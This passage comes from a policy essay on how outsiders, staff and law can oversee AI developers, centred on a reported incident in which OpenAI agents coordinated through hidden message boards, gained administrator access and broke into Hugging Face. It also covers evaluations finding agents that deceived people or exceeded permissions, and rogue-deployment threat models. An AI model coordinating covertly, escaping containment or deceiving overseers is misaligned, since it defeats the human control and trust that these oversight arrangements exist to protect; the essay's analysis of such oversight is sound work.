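OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at its offices over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI asked them back and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.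 The investigators could not query the main model involved.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, and how they reasoned and behaved. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, similar message boards during earlier training, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty word for word. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

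METR also admitted that it knew its investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor who takes no fee may still want to be invited again, which could have the same effect as the hope of future business among auditors in Gujarat.

### Could tests of the finished model have caught it?

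In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also gives three general reasons not to rely on such tests. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The danger may depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. And models may recognise that they are being tested.

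The timing supports Apollo's argument. METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, on 26 June, 12 days before the ExploitGym experiments began. The attack still happened, and the main model involved was an internal one. OpenAI also says in its technical report that its product guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. An auditor who tested a finished product with those guardrails would therefore have seen a safer system than the one in OpenAI's research environment.

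Outside tests could have revealed part of the danger. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) reports that hacking benchmarks and expert assessments had already led the research group Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. This evidence gave OpenAI a reason to isolate its agents more carefully, but it could not reveal that the shared software store had left a gap or that hundreds of agents would use it.

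Apollo concludes that evaluators need to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It gives good reasons for earlier and wider access, but whether evaluators must be there all the time is a separate question, which the sequence of events helps to answer.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who might have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board | A reviewer with access to training records |
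| 26 June | According to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to the software store | A reviewer with access to security records |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main message board | Somebody monitoring the agents live |
| 10–11 July | Agents found the login details and broke into Hugging Face | Somebody monitoring the agents live |

The first warning came about six weeks before the July experiments. An outside reviewer who came every month would have visited in that time. If the warning was equally likely to fall at any point between visits, a quarterly reviewer would have had a 47 per cent chance of visiting (42/90 days), and an annual one a 12 per cent chance (42/365). The reviewer would still have had to notice the warning, understand it and persuade OpenAI to act.

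Once the agents had the login details, they took only about a day to break in. Without an automatic alarm, even an evaluator who worked at OpenAI every day might have been too slow to stop them.

OpenAI's own staff were inside the company throughout, and that clearly wasn't enough. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, write that the company missed several chances to spot the activity from late May onwards. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. An independent evaluator might have taken the message board more seriously than a research team with other priorities, but that is an argument for independence and the power to raise an alarm, rather than for being inside the company.

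Auditors have alternatives to constant presence at a company. The UK AI Security Institute describes testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including when a model in training exceeds the previous best or gains new tools. Apollo Research has proposed that outsiders review training runs, which would let them examine unfinished models at several companies.

Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, because AI systems change quickly and evaluators need to check that fixes keep working. They would accept periodic reviews, with extra visits after serious incidents, only as a temporary measure. Their best argument is that a reviewer who can look around freely is more likely to find problems nobody anticipated. A company can agree to call in a reviewer when a model exceeds a certain test score, but probably nobody at OpenAI had listed agents leaving messages in folder names as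 a reason to call one.

That requires continuous access, though not necessarily working on site. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could in theory work remotely, as some employees do, but expect those on site to learn more from staff and to handle sensitive systems more securely. Apollo also has a stake in this debate, since it announced in November that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months.

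### What do outsiders keep?

Working from outside the company helps auditors keep their tests secret. In *Position* (2025), Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, partly to keep test questions hidden from the developer. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can improve the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. An evaluator who runs tests on the company's computers must either trust the company not to look or find a technical way to stop it from looking.

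Outsiders can also compare companies more fairly, because they can ask every model the same questions and score the answers the same way. An auditor who reads training records at one company but only interviews managers at another may find more faults at the first simply because it was more open. Casper and colleagues therefore want audit reports to state what access the auditors had and what methods they used. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also asks evaluators to disclose what kind of access they had, and asks companies to admit several evaluation organisations.

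An outsider who has tested only a public product has no confidential information for the company to remove from the report. Auditors who are given more access usually accept more restrictions. The investigators at OpenAI learned far more about the attack than anyone could have by querying a finished model, but they could not publish everything they found. METR's concern about future invitations suggests that even an outside organisation can lose some of its independence if its access depends on the company's goodwill. A legal right to see the records would remove much of the pressure to keep that goodwill.

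## What have evaluators working inside AI companies found and published?

The evaluators who worked inside AI companies during 2026 were there by invitation, and each company negotiated what they could see and publish. They still produced important findings, the most striking of which is METR's November estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the report on trust.

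### The pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. The companies also shared unpublished information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved the confidential details that METR could disclose. After that, METR wrote a public report on all four.

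METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down.

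METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives some of the reasons. The agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain lasting power. The attack on Hugging Face that July fits this description fairly well. METR staff have also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, which is further evidence that access helps evaluators find problems.

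The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a real improvement, because it previously had to submit certain reports for approval. But a company could still withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its confidential information. Suppose six companies join such an exercise and METR finds poor monitoring at two of them. If those two withdraw, the public report will cover only the four with decent monitoring. It will be accurate about those four, but readers who assume it describes the whole industry will be misled, and they won't know that any company left.

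Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed these changes in the report only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without notice to readers.

METR's work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and it wrote that this had affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. This was partly why it offered the silent exit. It also seldom objected to redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

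Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary caution. Avoiding comparisons harms the public more, because a government deciding which of four developers to inspect first would want to know which has the weakest safeguards. Alicante's farmers could make that kind of comparison by reading the board outside the tavern. A comment accompanying METR's summary draws a harsh conclusion from the admission: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

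### September's promises

The attack on Hugging Face made company leaders much more willing to promise outsiders greater access. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. He cited supervisors inside banks as a precedent, although bank examiners have legal powers that these evaluators lack. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise.

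Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, welcoming calls by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft for embedded evaluators. The signatories then set out what would make the evaluators credible. A company shouldn't own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company could redact only to protect intellectual property, sensitive customer information, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a time-limited process.

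They also wanted protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would continue even if an evaluator embarrassed the company. The Gujarat experiment addressed the same funding problem by paying pollution auditors from a central fund. They also wanted evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

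Apollo Research published its own principles on 30 September. It warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight when deciding how to develop AI. The forum's letter leaves out that last condition, which the later Ugandan clinic trial suggests matters a good deal.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

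Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that Anthropic gave the six evaluators equipment and a workspace, and that it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the evaluators can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. The access, at least, comes close to what the forum's letter demanded.

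Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

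OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Most of the four have a fairly specific job. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception and manipulation. Apollo will examine four claims about whether models try to subvert human control:

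- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this and the other projects valuable and the four organisations credible.

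Goodfire's role differs from that of the other evaluators. Its researchers, who specialise in reading models' internal workings, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

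The table compares the METR pilot with the three later arrangements that most closely resemble an independent assessment and have the clearest terms. "Tokens" are the units of text that AI models process, so free tokens mean free use of a company's models.

| | METR pilot with four companies | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Best internal models and unpublished information | Close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models; selected tests and transcripts |
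| Duration | One month | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Payment and support | Access and tokens from the companies | No payment for the November assessment; free tokens | Computing resources and staff support | No payment; free computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction right | Any non-public information about the company | Any non-public information, in the November assessment | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
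| Right to describe limits | METR noted redactions it judged highly relevant | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Can explain redactions, gaps and OpenAI's refusals to confirm facts | Can list refused requests and say how they affected its conclusions |
| Who can end it? | Any company, silently | Anthropic can withdraw access | Ends after four months; more access needs OpenAI's consent | Ends after six weeks; more access needs OpenAI's consent |

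### Is it really employee-like access?

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an OpenAI employee. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

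The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was one OpenAI had not released. If Transluce found a similar danger in an unreleased model during the pilot, it couldn't tell the public. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee if that isn't enough. This gives somebody above the managers a chance to act, as the forum's signatories wanted, but the public has to rely on the committee.

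Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the records, it can report the gap. If the records are missing and OpenAI won't confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also makes informal conversations, a supposed advantage of working on site, much less useful.

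NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further objections from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Von Arx argued that employees are important because they can tell evaluators what the evaluations are missing.

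OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

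These replies are reasonable for a first attempt, but they don't quite answer Von Arx. An employee worried about a safety problem may well be worried about managers too, and is less likely to approach an evaluator who has to tell the company first. OpenAI could fix this without exposing any secrets to the public, since the evaluators are already obliged to protect confidential information.

Apollo has since become more critical. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo had planned to examine training, testing and internal use. It now says the limits are too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

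Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to admit these organisations. He thinks it plausibly satisfies OpenAI's commitments under a White House accord but clearly falls short of Altman's promise of 12 September. Some former OpenAI safety researchers have called the conditions unacceptable.

Apollo Research accepts terms that it considers inadequate partly because it can say publicly that they are inadequate. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's consent to this as essential and calls such rights "meta-transparency". A careful reader can then discount a reassuring result that rests on very little access. But not everyone reads that carefully, and a company can mention a respected evaluator in its announcements however little the evaluator sees.

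### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

METR's November report shows what deeper access can produce. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so most of the work took place before the October announcement. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

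METR wanted to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research. If it is, each generation of models could help build the next one sooner, which would leave less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one measure, and compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

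| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |
| Growth of the index since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same index, with other reasonable methods | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | – |

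At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it would previously have made in nearly 23 months. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the increase, perhaps 80 per cent, but is very unsure. If the share is 80 per cent and the effects simply add up, Anthropic would have progressed at roughly 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI.

Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure of 1.4: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to tests than other developers do. If the first is right, part of the apparent acceleration comes from a baseline that was too low.

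Being inside the company improved the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models make it hard to maintain that there had been one jump in ability and no lasting change in pace, which someone looking only at public models could argue. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The result surprised METR's team, who hadn't expected much acceleration.

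According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Readers can't check this finding well because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when the company achieves or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it.

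Cotra may be right, but METR's public numbers aren't enough to tell. The central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and the plausible range extends well above and below it. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas the policy concerns overall capabilities. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, so even she had to judge from the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

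METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, with access to a private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public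 statement wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the company was, and nobody could have known that from the public report alone.

### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on anything removed. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

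Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason has some merit, because evidence about how a company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same, which might increase the danger that METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more in a particular case.

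METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might reach a different conclusion from the same data, so the redactions matter more than they would if the evidence were clear.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had raised a similar worry in September, again in a personal capacity. She thinks outside evaluators can play a valuable role, but that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can keep a client's ledger private because readers broadly know what checks the auditor made. But an evaluator who estimates AI risk is giving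 an expert opinion, and readers need the evidence to judge it.

Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions in return, though he would have liked fewer. He supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Legislators could then check whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions without giving it to competitors. OpenAI's arrangement to send Transluce's full findings to a board committee is similar, but that committee is on OpenAI's side of the agreement, whereas Congress is independent of Anthropic.

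### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The article appeared in September, before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's new access.

On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre it shares with some AI company staff. Accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the same rules. AI safety is a small field, and someone with no ties to the companies may also lack the knowledge to evaluate them, which explains the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

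METR's record is the best evidence that it has not been completely captured. In May METR (2026) publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report. In November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, METR published a finding that suggested the company might have passed one of its own warning thresholds. However, investors may have welcomed the news that Anthropic was improving its models so quickly. Published criticism also cannot show what METR decided to leave out, and METR has admitted that its relationships affected such decisions during the pilot.

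METR doesn't need Anthropic's money. By August METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It does need access, and METR acknowledges that companies have provided it with both access and tokens. The calculation for Gujarat's auditors therefore still applies, with *V* now the value of future access and *L* the harm to the evaluator's reputation if people discover that it softened a finding. The chance of discovery is still *q*. The new term is *r*, the chance that a harsh finding costs the evaluator its access. If nothing else mattered to the evaluator, it would report honestly when

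*q* × *L* ≥ *r* × *V*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access is worth 100 to an evaluator, a harsh finding has a 30 per cent chance (*r*) of ending that access, and the damage from being exposed for leaving the finding out is 200. The chance of exposure (*q*) would have to be at least 15 per cent to keep the evaluator honest. Using several evaluators, as the forum's letter recommends, raises *q*, because one may publish what another left out. A legal right of access would reduce *r* to almost zero.

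Gyges's complaint about staffing is also fair, at least for the work METR has finished. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 27 person-weeks. Two resident inspectors at an American nuclear plant provide nearly four times as much each year. The larger team now at Anthropic should help, although it has to follow a company whose products change much faster than a reactor.

Gyges is most convincing about METR's lack of authority over Anthropic. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports lets METR publish an unwelcome conclusion, but METR still can't stop a training run, impose a penalty or insist on staying. Gyges also says that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks suspiciously like an attempt to evade oversight. The evidence doesn't support so strong a charge, because Anthropic opened itself to criticism by giving METR data that damaged the company's public account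 of its progress.

### Who can dismiss the evaluators, and what do they lose?

The irrigators Ostrom studied could fire a lazy guard, but the people most at risk from a dangerous model can't replace an evaluator who overlooks the danger. METR's staff answer to METR, which depends on donors for money and on AI companies for access. Transluce and Apollo are in the same position. The companies can end that access, so the evaluators' independence helps the public only while it lasts.

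The evaluators have some stake in the result, because a catastrophe would harm them like everyone else, and their reputations would suffer if they had declared a model safe shortly before it did serious harm. But unlike a farmer who misses a theft, an evaluator who misses a skipped safety test will usually lose nothing. Concern about AI may make evaluators conscientious anyway, and it is probably why some of them chose the work, but the arrangement Ostrom described doesn't depend on the monitors' conscience.

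Anthropic's early talks with Hugging Face are interesting because July's attack showed Hugging Face the harm poor containment can cause and gave it a direct interest in preventing a repeat. It would be closer to the downstream farmer's position than any current evaluator is. Having been a victim doesn't make it a good evaluator in every area, though. Irene Solaiman, its head of policy, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

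Hugging Face also can't represent everyone whom AI might harm. Its experience is most relevant to cyberattacks, and much less relevant to biological weapons or job losses. OpenAI's agents attacked it, but Anthropic is the company considering letting it in. Any business Hugging Face did with Anthropic could conflict with the forum's conditions. Unless Anthropic offers it better terms than it gives evaluators other than METR, Hugging Face would see less than METR does and have less freedom to publish its findings, even though it has the most direct experience of being attacked.

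## Can staff, rival companies and affected users monitor AI developers?

Employees, rival developers and the people who use AI systems can all see some of what a developer does without an invitation. They also resemble the people Ostrom described more closely than METR or Apollo do. Staff and rival companies belong to the community that creates the risk, and users belong to the much larger community that bears it. But each group lacks something that the farmer watching the irrigation gate had.

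### What staff see, and what it costs to speak

Staff who train a model or read its logs every day can notice a problem long before an outsider. One OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff also know which tests were skipped to meet a deadline, and who objected. They learn this by doing their jobs, much as a farmer waiting for water learned what the neighbours were doing.

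Employees mostly have a personal stake in staying quiet. A farmer who caught a thief got more water, whereas an employee who reports the company may lose a salary, a career in a small field and valuable shares. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little use because the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal.

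In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues think almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. They are campaigning for a stronger law, but their point holds even if OpenAI's account is true. Staff who can't tell why a co-worker lost her job may decide it's safer to say nothing.

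### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious AI incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the authority to deal with it. They can also report breaches of SB 53, such as a company misleading the public about catastrophic risks. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

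Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they have done about it. They must also share reports with directors and officers every quarter, but not with anyone the report accuses.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists several gaps. The law doesn't cover contractors or outside evaluators, though companies use both for safety work. It doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. The law is also unclear about which employees count as responsible for serious incidents, and a court may have to decide. LawAI thinks companies could often work out who had used the anonymous reporting channel, especially if only a few people had access to it, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try.

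SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition includes risks from models that evade their developer's control, as in July's attack on Hugging Face. But a break-in at one company would probably not have reached either threshold, so an OpenAI researcher who foresaw the attack and warned the Attorney General might have had no protection on the ground of catastrophic risk. New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, covers a serious danger to even one person.

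The official penalty for retaliation is also tiny. California's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002 per cent of the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a developer "large". An employee's lawsuit for damages is a bigger threat, but suing takes money and several years.

The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission set the same date for extending the EU's protection against retaliation to people who report breaches of the Act. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can use the AI Office's reporting tool in any official EU language, according to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. They can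 also answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

The EU deadlines suit product safety better than frontier AI. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office has seven working days to acknowledge a report, fourteen to say whether it can handle the case, and three months, or six in exceptional cases, to explain what it has done. If somebody had reported OpenAI's message board in late May, the AI Office could have met the three-month deadline by replying in late August, after the agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

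The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The draft Great American AI Act has its own version. Sayidali and colleagues think Grassley's bill is the best of the three. They prefer its "substantial and specific" standard to California's because courts have never interpreted that phrase to require a catastrophe.

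| | California (SB 53) | European Union | Grassley's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Staff responsible for serious AI risks; all employees if they report a breach of the law | People with a work connection to the company | AI employees; the defence-bill version adds contractors |
| What can they report? | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law | Breaches of the AI Act | Substantial and specific dangers, and breaches of the law |
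| Does a danger have to be illegal? | No, but it must pass a very high threshold | Yes | No |
| Whom can they tell? | Managers, responsible colleagues and government | The company and the authorities | The company and government |

All of these help employees speak up, but they do less to make anyone act on what employees report. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a company hasn't broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Valencia's water court, by contrast, had to rule on farmers' complaints.

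### Three dismissals at OpenAI

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang was a programme manager.

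OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that it also described a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October it said its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed. In the same statement, covered in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), it denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns and said it never dismisses people for raising them. It has not published the details, and it has not itself linked the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

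Korbak says OpenAI did make that link, but only orally, when it told him in a meeting that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says a guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI's reason for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it but nobody did. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

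In a joint letter of 8 October, the three denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns to The Information, a news site that had reported in September on how hard OpenAI's latest model was to monitor. They wrote that current employees were now afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR or to give outside auditors much less access.

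Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have been doing his job and still have told METR something that OpenAI's rules required him to withhold. Nobody outside the company can judge without the evidence, which is a good reason to have someone independent review it. OpenAI kept working with METR, which joined its November programme. But the October case gives employees one more reason not to approach an evaluator such as Apollo, which may have to tell the company first.

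Whatever happened, the case shows a gap in the law. SB 53 protects an employee who tells the Attorney General or a manager about a catastrophic risk, but METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI, so telling METR about such a risk would probably not have been protected. Lawmakers could fix this by also protecting reports to approved evaluators. An evaluator would often understand a technical warning better than a state lawyer would, and already has a duty to keep the company's secrets.

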